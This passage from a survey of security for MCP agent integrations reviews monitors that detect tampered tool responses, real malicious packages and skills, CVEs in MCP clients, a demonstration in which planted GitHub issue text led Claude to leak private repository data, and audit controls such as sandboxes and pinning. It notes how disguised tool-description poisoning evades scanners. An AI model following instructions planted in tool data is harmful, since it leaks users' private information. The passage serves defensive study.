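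A monitor that checks the agent's real calls doesn't need to make any of its own, so it can also cover tools that are unsafe to test. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor, SHIELD, which sits between the server and the agent. It uses the server's first answers in a session to learn which fields are normally present, how many records to expect and what range the numbers fall in. If a later answer differs too much, SHIELD blocks it and sends the agent an error. SHIELD can also have a language model judge whether an answer is plausible, but the main results rely on the simpler checks.

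Researchers gave six models 360 tasks on servers that returned correct data for a number of calls and then began to falsify or withhold it. The tool definitions never changed. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer relied on the manipulated data. The defence, SHIELD, reduced the average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%, with large differences between types of attack.

| What the server did | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
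|---|---|---|
| Reversed a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Altered values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Returned real data about the wrong subject | 90.6% | 74.0% |

Data about the wrong subject is hard to detect because it looks normal. If an agent asks for one company's share price and receives another's, the answer has the right fields and a believable number.

When the server returned nothing, the attack succeeded almost every time with or without SHIELD, which can detect missing data but can't restore it. SHIELD can still replace a series of futile calls with a clear error, so it is more useful than the overall average suggests.

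SHIELD's overall accuracy was 66.2%, and its false-alarm rate was 7.7%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the false-alarm rate low, which seems generous for an agent that makes many calls. If false alarms were independent, an agent making 15 calls to an honest server would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

The method also assumes that the server is honest at first. If a server falsifies data from the first call, the false data becomes the baseline. A server that changes its answers slowly enough can also keep each change below the threshold. The researchers acknowledge both problems but haven't measured how much they matter. They also didn't run the same attacks from the first call, so their results don't establish their claim that agents trust the false data because of the honest period.

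The models resisted theft much better than they detected false information. Even without SHIELD, a server that tried to make the agent fetch secrets such as login keys in a single step succeeded at most 11.4% of the time with any model. For read-only tools like those in the study, a server that turns malicious may therefore be more likely to corrupt the agent's work than to take control of the agent.

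### Monitoring files and network connections

A sandbox can record actions that never appear in a tool's answer. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a sandbox with two other checks. The system first makes test calls and has a language model compare the results with the tool's description. It then runs real calls in a sandbox that limits and logs access to files and network addresses. Finally, it periodically compares recent calls with earlier ones.

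In tests with 16 kinds of rug pull, the system stopped 79% to 98% of them on average, depending on which model made the judgements. Without the system, every rug pull succeeded. With five of the six models, the sandbox stage caught more than any other stage, which suggests that direct evidence of what a tool does is more useful here than its answers.

The false alarm rate varied even more. The system wrongly flagged 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini and 29% with Qwen3-235B, so the paper's claim that the system avoids false positives is true for only some models. The system also labels its test calls as mock calls. If that label reaches a malicious server, the server could behave well just for the test.

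Zhou and colleagues designed the system for servers that users run themselves. With a remote server, users can see on their own network that data goes to the server, but not where the operator sends it next.

Ordinary network security tools currently add little. Sohail (2026) simulated MCP traffic in *When Agents Look Like Beacons* and examined it with Suricata, a program that searches network traffic for known attack patterns. Suricata's 44,236 rules produced no useful alerts, even on decrypted messages. The simulation didn't include a real theft, so this mainly shows that the standard rules contain nothing specific to MCP. Decryption exposed the names and arguments of tool calls, so a company could write its own rules.

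Sohail also tested RITA, a program that looks for the regularly timed connections malware makes to its operator. RITA scored all the MCP traffic zero, which Sohail presents as a gap in detection. But it also scored the simulated malware zero, because the one-minute recordings contained too few connections for it to analyse. The experiment therefore can't show whether RITA would distinguish the two.

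A host can instead record or restrict where a local server sends data. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment that runs servers in isolation and logs their outgoing web requests. Such a log could show that a server contacted an unfamiliar destination, but a malicious server may not need to contact one.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested a tool that was allowed to contact a text-recognition service. Limiting the tool's destinations stopped a version that opened its own connection to an attacker. Another version saved confidential items from personnel and board documents and added them to its next permitted request. It leaked data in all three trials under every configuration of the restrictions. The researchers detected no leak when they ran separate copies of the tool, each able to see only certain items, because no copy held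 data from an earlier call.

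## Attacks and flaws found in practice

Evidence about the dangers of integrations comes from malicious integrations that people installed, vulnerabilities in legitimate software, researchers' demonstrations, and surveys of thousands of servers. News reports often mix these together. A demonstration on a researcher's own account has no victims, and attackers may never exploit a vulnerability. Surveys can estimate how common a weakness is, but not how much harm it has done.

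### The mail server that copied every message

The best-documented malicious MCP server is `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to the security company Koi, which disclosed the attack in September 2025, versions up to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

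Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then found the line. The developer didn't answer their questions and deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding mail. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

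The package was also an impersonation. The developer had copied the official server's code from GitHub, added the malicious line and published the result on npm under the same name. Postmark said it was not involved and had not published its server on npm before the incident. Users might have avoided the package by looking for it in Postmark's documentation, without reading any code.

Nobody knows how many people had email stolen. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It started from a measured 1,500 weekly downloads and assumed that a fifth were in active use, each by an organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, an alert from Thailand's national computer security team, puts total downloads at a little over 1,600.

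According to ThaiCERT, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, after fifteen clean versions. Users had only two days to come to trust the package, which also weakens the idea that it was a long-trusted tool that became malicious. Anyone who first installed it after the malicious release received the malicious code immediately, while earlier users who updated were victims of a rug pull.

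Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16. Pinning the tool definitions would therefore not have revealed the change, but pinning the package version would have kept the host on a clean copy.

### Packages and skills that were malicious from the start

A package can be malicious from the first install, without a later update. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package from June 2026 called `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the official server for the Postgres database. During installation, it ran a script that sent the computer's name to an outside address. The script ran before any agent could load a tool definition, so reviewing the definitions in the host would have been too late.

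Malicious skills are much more numerous. Many come from ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. In February 2026, Koi used an OpenClaw assistant to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these listed fake prerequisites that installed Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

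These attacks relied on harmful text that people or their agents followed. Attackers used the same method in June, when a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" led developers and agents to run malicious installation steps, according to a summary by the European Union's security team that *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came mainly from a few large campaigns. Once installed, the skills mostly stole passwords, copied data and ran remote commands, as malicious software packages have done for years. A few attacked the agent itself. One used the agent's start-up features to remain active, and two others rewrote the description of the agent's identity and goals.

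Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely. Besides Koi's count, three larger scans covered several marketplaces: *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
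| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | At least 0.06% |

Much of the gap exists because Koi looked at one marketplace while it was under attack. The last figure is a minimum because the researchers reviewed only a sample of the skills their system flagged and counted only those that hid their purpose. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but it left some flags unreviewed for lack of time and counted renamed copies separately.

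One attacker can also raise the count by uploading the same skill many times. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. These shares don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill.

Automatic scans by the marketplaces give much higher figures. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that these scans marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Many of these are probably false alarms, since researchers who check skills by hand confirm few of them as malicious. The scans also miss real attacks. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to have security checks.

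### The mcp-remote flaw

CVE-2025-6514, a publicly recorded software vulnerability, affected `mcp-remote`, which connects hosts designed for local servers to remote ones. Users of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf relied on it before those products could connect to remote servers directly, and Cloudflare and Hugging Face recommended it in their guides.

The security company JFrog discovered the flaw in `mcp-remote` and disclosed it on 9 July 2025. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that a remote server can send the client a web address where the user should log in. Vulnerable versions opened that address without checking it properly, so a malicious server could use it to run a command on the user's computer. On Windows, JFrog's researchers gained full control over the command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had less control over what those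 programs did.

The flaw exposed anyone who used versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 to connect to an untrusted server. It also exposed people who connected to a legitimate server without encryption, if an attacker on the same network could alter the traffic. The maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure.

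This attack happened while the client was logging in, before the host had any tool call to show the user. It needed no change to the server and no mistake by a model.

### Cursor's approval flaw

Cursor can read its list of MCP servers from a file in a project folder. Each entry has a name and the command that starts the server. In July 2025, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu of the security company Check Point examined what happened when someone edited an entry that a user had already approved. They report in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) that Cursor tied the approval only to the entry's name.

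An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without asking, and again each time the colleague opened the project. The researchers demonstrated this by taking remote control of a test machine.

According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, and an attacker needed permission to edit the project or access to the file on the user's machine. This limited the danger from strangers, although one could still have attacked through a colleague's stolen account.

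Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Cursor now requires approval again after any edit to an entry, even an added space. This rule would be excessive for tool descriptions, which developers often revise, but launch commands probably change less often, and mistakenly approving one can give an attacker control of the whole computer.

### Other vulnerabilities in MCP software

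Two groups of researchers collected recorded vulnerabilities in February 2026. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 24 of 119 CVE records concerned the Model Context Protocol, since other products use the same initials. Most of the 24 were rated high or critical in severity. Common types included commands hidden in ordinary input and requests for files outside a permitted folder. The flaws affected servers, clients and development kits.

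*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 records from a similar search and kept 35, all concerning open-source servers. Cases from other sources brought its collection to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. The two studies used different inclusion criteria, and both could count only reported flaws.

Many more flaws probably remain unreported. Zha and colleagues checked some of the analyser's reports by hand, and most of those were real flaws. The total number of reports isn't a count of vulnerabilities, though, because most reports are unconfirmed and one server can have several. Their report of unsafe file-path handling in a widely used browser-automation server was initially rejected as out of scope, but the flaw was later corrected.

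### The GitHub data leak demonstration

In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed that an agent could leak private data through a trustworthy server. Its experiment, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), used the official GitHub server, Claude Desktop, Claude 4 Opus and a test account with one public code repository and several private ones.

1. The researchers, acting as an attacker, posted an issue in the public repository. Issues are public messages, usually about faults in the code, and this one contained instructions for an AI agent.
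2. As the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude read the planted issue, followed its instructions and fetched information from the private repositories.
4. It then put that information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which anyone could read because the repository was public.

The leaked details included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow".

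Invariant Labs found the problem using an automated analyser that looks for dangerous sequences of tool calls. Anyone whose agent could read both public issues and private repositories was potentially exposed, whichever host or model they used. The demonstration is not evidence that a real attacker exploited the problem.

The researchers recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked this leak. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a different protection, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys. The scan would stop an agent from publishing a recognizable key, but it would probably miss a salary or a travel plan because these look like ordinary text.

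### Which cases were rug pulls

People have used "rug pull" for several kinds of attack, but of the five named MCP cases, only `postmark-mcp` fits the term.

| Case | Did a tool description change? | Did the server's code change? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | No | Yes | An update copied users' mail |
| `mcp-server-postgres` | No | No | The package was malicious when installed |
| `mcp-remote` | No | No | The client handled a login address unsafely |
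| Cursor | No | No, but the launch command could | Cursor tied approval to a name |
| GitHub leak | No | No | An outsider's message contained instructions |

The database entry for the Cursor flaw refers to modified "MCP server definitions", which adds to the confusion. The phrase means the entries in Cursor's settings file, not the tool definitions that a server sends to the model.

Pinning tool definitions would have caught none of the five cases, so protection against changed descriptions doesn't address most of what has gone wrong so far. Invariant Labs' calculator demonstration did use a poisoned description, but it was also an experiment. Five cases are far too few to show that attackers avoid poisoned descriptions, and researchers may find malicious code more easily than poisoned descriptions.

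### Searching 14,353 servers for poisoned descriptions

The largest search for poisoned descriptions in the official registry found none. Kraishan's census, *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers for 31 patterns in eight classes, including tool poisoning, command injection and network services that anyone could use without logging in.

The census found no cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.027% for the true share, or about 4 servers in 14,353. If the true share were higher and the scanner recognized every case, finding none would be very unlikely.

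This bound seems too low, because the scanner looked for poisoning only in the tool definitions it could extract from the code, and it extracted them from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If each of those repositories stands for one server, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.09%. Poisoning of the kind the scanner recognizes would still be rare, but the evidence covers only about a third of the servers.

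### How the census corrected its figures

Pattern scanners often flag harmless code, so Kraishan checked 414 results by hand. The sample had 42 flags from each of the seven classes with any flags, 294 in total, plus 120 files without flags. Of the 294 flags, 165 were correct, so the scanner's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.56 in this sample.

Precision differed greatly between classes, so the census corrected each one separately:

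```
corrected share = flagged share × precision for that class
```

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for exposing a network service without a login. In the sample, 30 of 42 such flags were correct (a precision of 0.71), so the corrected share is 6.83%.

| Problem | Share of servers flagged | Correct flags in sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service without a login | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
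| Dependencies without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | No flags to check | No estimate |

Using the overall precision of 0.56 for every class would have put command injection at 0.59%, more than three times the corrected figure. The separate correction reduced the share of servers with at least one serious problem from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%.

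The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add problems that the scanner missed. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem, so the scanner seems to miss few problems of the common types. Kraishan did all the checking alone and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which makes the corrected figures more likely to be too low than too high.

### Why disguised poisoning would escape

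The hand checks provide almost no evidence of how well the scanner detects poisoning. The scanner flagged no poisoning, so there were no such flags to check, and 120 other files are too few to find something so rare.

The scanner's four patterns for poisoning look for obvious signs, such as instructions to ignore earlier orders, hide an action from the user or read a file of passwords first. An attacker can word a request for the same data as an ordinary requirement. In Li and colleagues' tests, automatically rewritten descriptions were harder for scanners to catch.

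Reviewing code on GitHub can also miss problems, because users may receive something different. The official Postmark code on GitHub was clean while the npm package with the same name was stealing email. A remote server's operator can also send descriptions that never appear in any public repository. The census excluded the third of registry servers for which it had no code, and these may differ from the rest.

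### How many servers lack a login

The corrected 6.8% is much lower than other published figures for missing logins, mainly because the studies counted different things. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% had no authentication at all. *Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% of the live servers it tested lacked OAuth.

| Share | Servers examined | What the figure counts |
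|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 14,353 with public code | Code that could leave a service open, after correction |
| 22.8% | 464 live servers | Tools that anyone could call without credentials |
| 40.55% | 7,973 remote servers | No authentication |
| 91.8% | 414 live servers | No OAuth, though some used keys or other tokens |

The 22.8% figure also comes from *Exposed by Design*, which counted 106 such servers in one of its scans. The census figure is lowest partly because many registry servers run only on the user's machine and have no network service to protect.

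The census examined code but didn't check whether anyone was running it on the internet. Also, a missing login isn't always a flaw. A server that gives out public weather forecasts may not need one, but a server that runs commands almost certainly does.

### Stars, updates and serious findings

Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of security findings (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match), although users often treat stars as a sign of quality. When the servers were divided into ten groups by popularity, 7.5% of the most popular group had a serious finding. The highest share, 18.6%, was in the second least popular group, with no steady trend between the two.

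Stars matter more among servers of similar age and code size. In Kraishan's model, the odds of a serious finding for a server with 1,000 stars are about a fifth of those for a similar server with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, and servers with more code have more findings, which largely cancels the benefit. All the visible characteristics in the model together explain only a small part of the variation, so they are a poor substitute for a security check.

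Changes between versions were a better warning sign. Among 6,699 servers with several versions, those with "silent" drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding compared with stable servers. Odds are the chance of having such a finding divided by the chance of not having one, so if 5% of stable servers had one, about 13.5% of servers with silent drift would.

This doesn't show that the changes caused the problems. Kraishan suggests that both may result from careless development. The comparison also didn't adjust for age, size or number of versions, any of which could contribute. This result and the one for stars both use the scanner's uncorrected flags, so false alarms could account for some of the difference. The drift result could help a reviewer decide which servers to check first, but it isn't evidence that these servers were turning malicious.

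### The dispute over how common poisoning is

Other surveys report far more poisoning than the census. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and others that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. At that rate, the census would have found about 790 cases instead of none. Kraishan argues that such disagreements may come as much from how researchers tune their scanners as from real differences between servers. This is plausible here because neither figure comes with a measured precision for poisoning.

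*Exposed by Design* flagged 47 of its 414 live servers (11.4%) for tool poisoning, a category in which it also includes tool lists that change without notice. One of its tests puts a false tool definition in the input of a call and checks whether the definition appears in a later response. A server that merely repeats its input could fail this test, so the 47 flagged servers are not necessarily malicious.

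*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, which is closer to a census of servers, found 18 with suspicious descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. These counts come from four of the six registries it studied, so dividing them by its full total of servers would understate how common both problems were.

Poisoning may get too much attention compared with ordinary flaws. Most of the recorded vulnerabilities are of types that programmers have known for decades, and they have known remedies. Kraishan recommends that server frameworks accept connections only from the same machine by default and keep authentication on unless developers deliberately turn it off. A few such changes could protect thousands of future servers, including those whose developers know little about security.

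The opposing view is that a rare attack on a popular server could matter more than thousands of flaws in servers nobody uses. The census gives every server equal weight, but half of the servers scanned had no stars. In an invented example, if 1,000 servers with open services had ten users each and one poisoned server had 50,000, the poisoned server would have five-sixths of the affected users. A malicious server can also attack everyone who connects, while a flaw causes harm only if someone exploits it.

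Attackers may be able to hijack established servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found that setup examples on the registry MCP.so could expose developers' access tokens, which would let an attacker change a legitimate server. It also found links to renamed or deleted GitHub projects whose old names an attacker could claim.

So far, though, this second view is based more on the possible damage than on known attacks. The malicious Postmark and Postgres packages were imitations, not popular servers that an attacker had taken over, and the flaw in the widely used `mcp-remote` was an ordinary programming error. The evidence therefore better supports safer defaults as the priority for people who maintain registries and frameworks. A company that uses only a dozen popular servers has more reason to worry about a malicious update to one of them, because the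 registry's averages mostly describe software the company will never install.

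## Auditing integrations like privileged software libraries

A software library is code from another developer that a program uses. A privileged library can access something sensitive, such as passwords or payments. Careful companies list these libraries, review their code, lock the versions they use and check updates before installing them. Integrations warrant the same treatment because they also come from third parties, run with the user's authority and can change after approval.

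The attacks and flaws found so far fit the comparison with privileged software libraries fairly well. Pinning versions and checking publishers guard against packages like `postmark-mcp`, and an inventory would have shown who needed the `mcp-remote` fix. The NSA advises organizations that already audit code to apply their strictest review profile to MCP servers.

### The controls and their MCP equivalents

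| Control | Library | Local MCP server | Remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and named owner | Package, version and responsible person | Also the hosts, tools and keys | Also the operator and web address |
| Source review | Read or scan the code | Review the code and every tool definition | Review the definitions, and the code if the operator shares it |
| Fixed version | Lock the package and its dependencies | Do the same, and pin the definitions | Pin the definitions only |
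| Signed releases and provenance | Check who published and built the package | Do the same | Check the operator's identity |
| Least privilege | Limit the program that contains the library | Use a sandbox, a narrow key and a short list of tools | Use narrow token scopes and a short list of tools |
| Review on update | Read the changes first | Read the changes to code and definitions | Compare definitions and test some answers |
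| Fast removal | Release the program without the library | Stop the server, delete it and revoke its keys | Disconnect it and revoke its token |

An integration is easier to confine than a library. A library runs inside the program that uses it and normally shares all of that program's access. A local MCP server is a separate program, so a company can restrict it without changing the host.

The inventory is harder to keep complete, because developers can start a server for an experiment without telling anyone. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes these "shadow" servers in the beta version of its top ten MCP risks. The NSA recommends scanning the company's network for them, and recording every MCP server's version, patch history and known security problems. A good inventory also speeds up removal. When the developer of `postmark-mcp` deleted it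 from npm, installed copies kept working, so each company had to find its own copies.

A provenance record adds to a signature by showing which source code and build process produced a release. For `postmark-mcp`, a record linking the npm package to a repository other than Postmark's would have been a warning.

After an update, reviewers should also look for permissions to remove. Shen and colleagues point out that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them after developers retire those features.

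### Precedents from package sites and browsers

Browser extension stores and package sites such as npm and PyPI grew quickly because almost anyone could publish on them. According to Gaire and colleagues, malicious uploads later forced the operators to adopt stronger signing, publisher checks and reputation systems. The official MCP registry already checks publishers.

An npm lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. A company can use one for a local MCP server to prevent dependencies from changing while the server's version number stays the same. The lockfile doesn't help if the launch command ignores it and downloads the newest release each time.

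Chrome offers a precedent for re-approval. If an extension's update adds certain permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees to them. Chrome tries to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate, according to *Extension Permissions*, in the documentation for Chromium, Chrome's open-source base.

Chrome decides whether an update needs consent by comparing the old and new warning messages, not the permissions themselves. For example, an extension that can read a user's browsing history can already work out which sites the user visits most, so Chromium shows no extra warning if an update adds a separate permission for the most-visited sites. Some permissions have no warning at all. A reply in *Extension new permissions* (Lobanov, 2025), a thread on the Chromium extensions mailing list, confirms that most permissions with a warning trigger a prompt, unless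 the user has already accepted something broader.

This is close to the *SchemaCaps* rule, which requires approval when a tool's authority might grow. The check is easier in Chrome because Chrome defines and enforces the permissions itself. MCP has no standard set of permissions, so a host must infer from a tool's arguments whether its authority has grown.

Developers can lose users when an update requires new consent. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed access to site settings, such as those for cookies and cameras. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users for consent. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day.

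This is one developer's experience, and some of those users may have made a sensible decision. But it gives developers a reason to request broad permissions at the start, so that users don't question later updates. A reviewer should therefore ask why a new server needs each permission, including any for features that don't exist yet.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A user can keep an old copy of a library, but the operator of a remote server decides which code runs. Even the tool definitions may be hard to inspect in advance. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports that only 76 of 179 remote servers from two registries could be reached. Of these, 63 required a login before listing their tools, and six failed for other reasons. A scanner could examine only the remaining seven, and it found no poisoning.

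The sample overstates how common logins are, because 53 of the 63 servers used hosting from Smithery, which requires a login by default. Ten of the 20 servers reached through the official registry required one. A company that plans to use a server can usually log in with a test account, so login requirements mainly hinder public scanners that check thousands of servers.

Part of an integration's interface is also natural language. Programmers usually work with fixed interfaces that a machine can check, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues note. A programmer who reads a library's manual can catch a misleading sentence before acting on it, but a tool description goes straight to the model. An audit therefore has to cover the wording of tool descriptions as well as the code.

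An unused library function often does no harm, but a model can call any tool the host makes available, including one nobody wanted. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that GitHub's server offers more than 90 tools, some of them high-risk. It also found that almost all hosts enable new tools automatically, so an agent could gain a tool for deleting repositories through an update the user never saw. Approving a server should therefore mean approving specific tools and turning off the rest.

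A package site normally keeps old releases, so an auditor can compare them. The official MCP registry doesn't keep a history of tool definitions, so companies have to save their own copies. Otherwise, after an incident with a remote server, they may be unable to find out what text the model received.

### Permission manifests and sandboxes

An audit will sometimes miss a malicious or faulty server, so a company also needs to limit what the server can do. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, modeled on Android's app permissions.

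1. **Declare.** Each server has a *manifest*, a file that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The developer writes the manifest or corrects one that a language model has drafted from the code.
2. **Narrow.** Before the server starts, the user turns each capability into a specific permission, such as access to one folder or one web address.
3. **Confine.** The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that gives it only those files, settings and addresses.

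The second step provides much of the protection because the capabilities themselves are broad. Among 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so a manifest that listed only capabilities would permit most of what an attacker needs to steal data.

The researchers tested the system on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight and missed those on five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and the system stopped only some of them.

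| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A map server secretly contacts a different web address | Stopped | The address isn't on the list |
| A weather tool's description changes after three calls and tells the agent to read a settings file | Stopped | The file is off limits |
| A time server's description redirects cryptocurrency transfers made through another server | Missed | The other server is allowed to make transfers |
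| An attacker alters a server's database query | Missed | The server needs the database |

Fourteen servers are too few for a reliable success rate, but all the misses happened because the system can't block an attack that uses only permitted access. It would probably have missed the `postmark-mcp` attack too, because a blind copy of an email can travel through the same mail service as the original.

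Another gap is that the container downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts the network. A malicious installation script, like the one in the fake Postgres package, could still contact its author, although it would have less to steal inside the container.

Speed is not a good reason to avoid a sandbox, because the delays are small. The researchers found that the container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time. After that, common operations took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine, far less time than a call to a language model takes.

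The evidence on automatically generated manifests is more mixed. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and report an accuracy of 80.9%. But 71 developers never replied and four were still discussing theirs, so the figure covers only 21 manifests, of which 17 were correct. In a separate comparison with human-written manifests for 48 servers, 28 matched exactly. Most of the errors in the others were missing capabilities, which would usually make a server fail rather than give it too much access. A person still needs to check each generated manifest, but correcting a draft is easier than writing one from scratch.

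Integrations still need a sandbox even when their tool schemas are pinned. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents. The software pins tool schemas before any call but doesn't confine a local server's code.

### Separate keys, outbound limits and gateways

Each server should have its own key that grants only the access it needs. Bühler and colleagues found that 79.6% of the servers read settings from their environment, which is where local servers often get their keys. If a host gives every server the same environment, one server can read another's key. One developer reviewing a manifest asked for access to be limited to the exact settings the server used, which the container can enforce. Separate keys also let a company cut off one server without interrupting the rest.

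The NSA recommends filtering outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only particular addresses and types of request. This can protect a computer even if someone forgot to sandbox a server. However, a server can still hide stolen data in a request to a permitted address, as the text-recognition experiment described earlier showed.

A gateway is a program that sits between a company's agents and the servers they use. It can apply the same rules to every agent, block unapproved tools, and keep one log of all calls. The NSA warns that such products are limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. A gateway may hold credentials for many services and have access to all the traffic, so it needs at least as strict an audit as the servers behind it.

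### Attested admission

Some products also check a server's credentials before an agent can use it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system from Metere's company, Enclawed. The company wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without having access to every Gmail tool.

1. The server's operator publishes a signed document that identifies the server and states how sensitive the data it handles may be.
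2. The host checks the signature against a list of trusted keys. It also checks that the signer may vouch for that level of sensitivity, and that any web addresses named in the document include the server's own.
3. The host permits only the tools on a fixed list for that server. In the Gmail example, the agent can search messages and create drafts, but the host refuses a request to delete everything before it reaches Google.
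4. The host records each decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

In a test of the system, a language model produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected them all. This is unsurprising, as Metere acknowledges, because the list accepts only exact names and the model didn't have a trusted signing key. A smaller set of hand-picked attacks was more informative because it revealed that an earlier version didn't properly check which web address a document belonged to. Enclawed fixed this.

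The system's main weakness is that it doesn't monitor changes after admission. It permits tools by name, so a tool can remain permitted after its description changes or its input schema widens. Metere proposes leaving the detection of these changes to a separate monitor. The system also can't yet revoke a compromised signing key online. The open-source edition warns about a server that fails the check instead of blocking it.

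Public servers, including Google's, don't publish these documents. For Gmail, Enclawed relies on a file it signed itself. For now, the list of permitted tools is the more useful part of the design because a company can adopt it without the server operator's help.

### Current official guidance

Official guidance largely supports the library approach. The most detailed example is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a registry of trusted components, a regularly checked list of approved tools and versions, and software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. It also recommends a standard format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language, which an ordinary library audit wouldn't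 cover.

The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* calls for company registries, lists of allowed servers, signed releases and provenance checks to address the risk of servers changing after approval. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) covers sandboxes, least privilege and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises that guide in three principles: understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and keep monitoring it. On poisoned descriptions and tool outputs, the NSA refers readers to a 2025 Microsoft article about indirect prompt injection in MCP.

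The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of a leak and let the company control the version. But a local server can also read the user's files, so switching from a remote server without also following the NSA's advice to use a sandbox may replace one risk with another.

The six agencies go further than the library comparison, advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Judging by the growth in servers that can make payments, many people already use agents for riskier tasks. The guidance also doesn't include measurements of how much each recommendation helps, so tests like AgentBound's are more useful for deciding which to adopt first.

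### A worked audit record

Suppose a sales team wants its agent to schedule meetings. The calendar server is a local program with three tools: `list_events`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. The agent already has a mail reader and a web reader.

| Day | Stage | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | The team needs to read and create events. The sales operations manager will own the server. |
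| 3 | Review | The calendar company's website links to this package. The reviewer finds no problem in the code or definitions. Nobody needs `delete_event`. |
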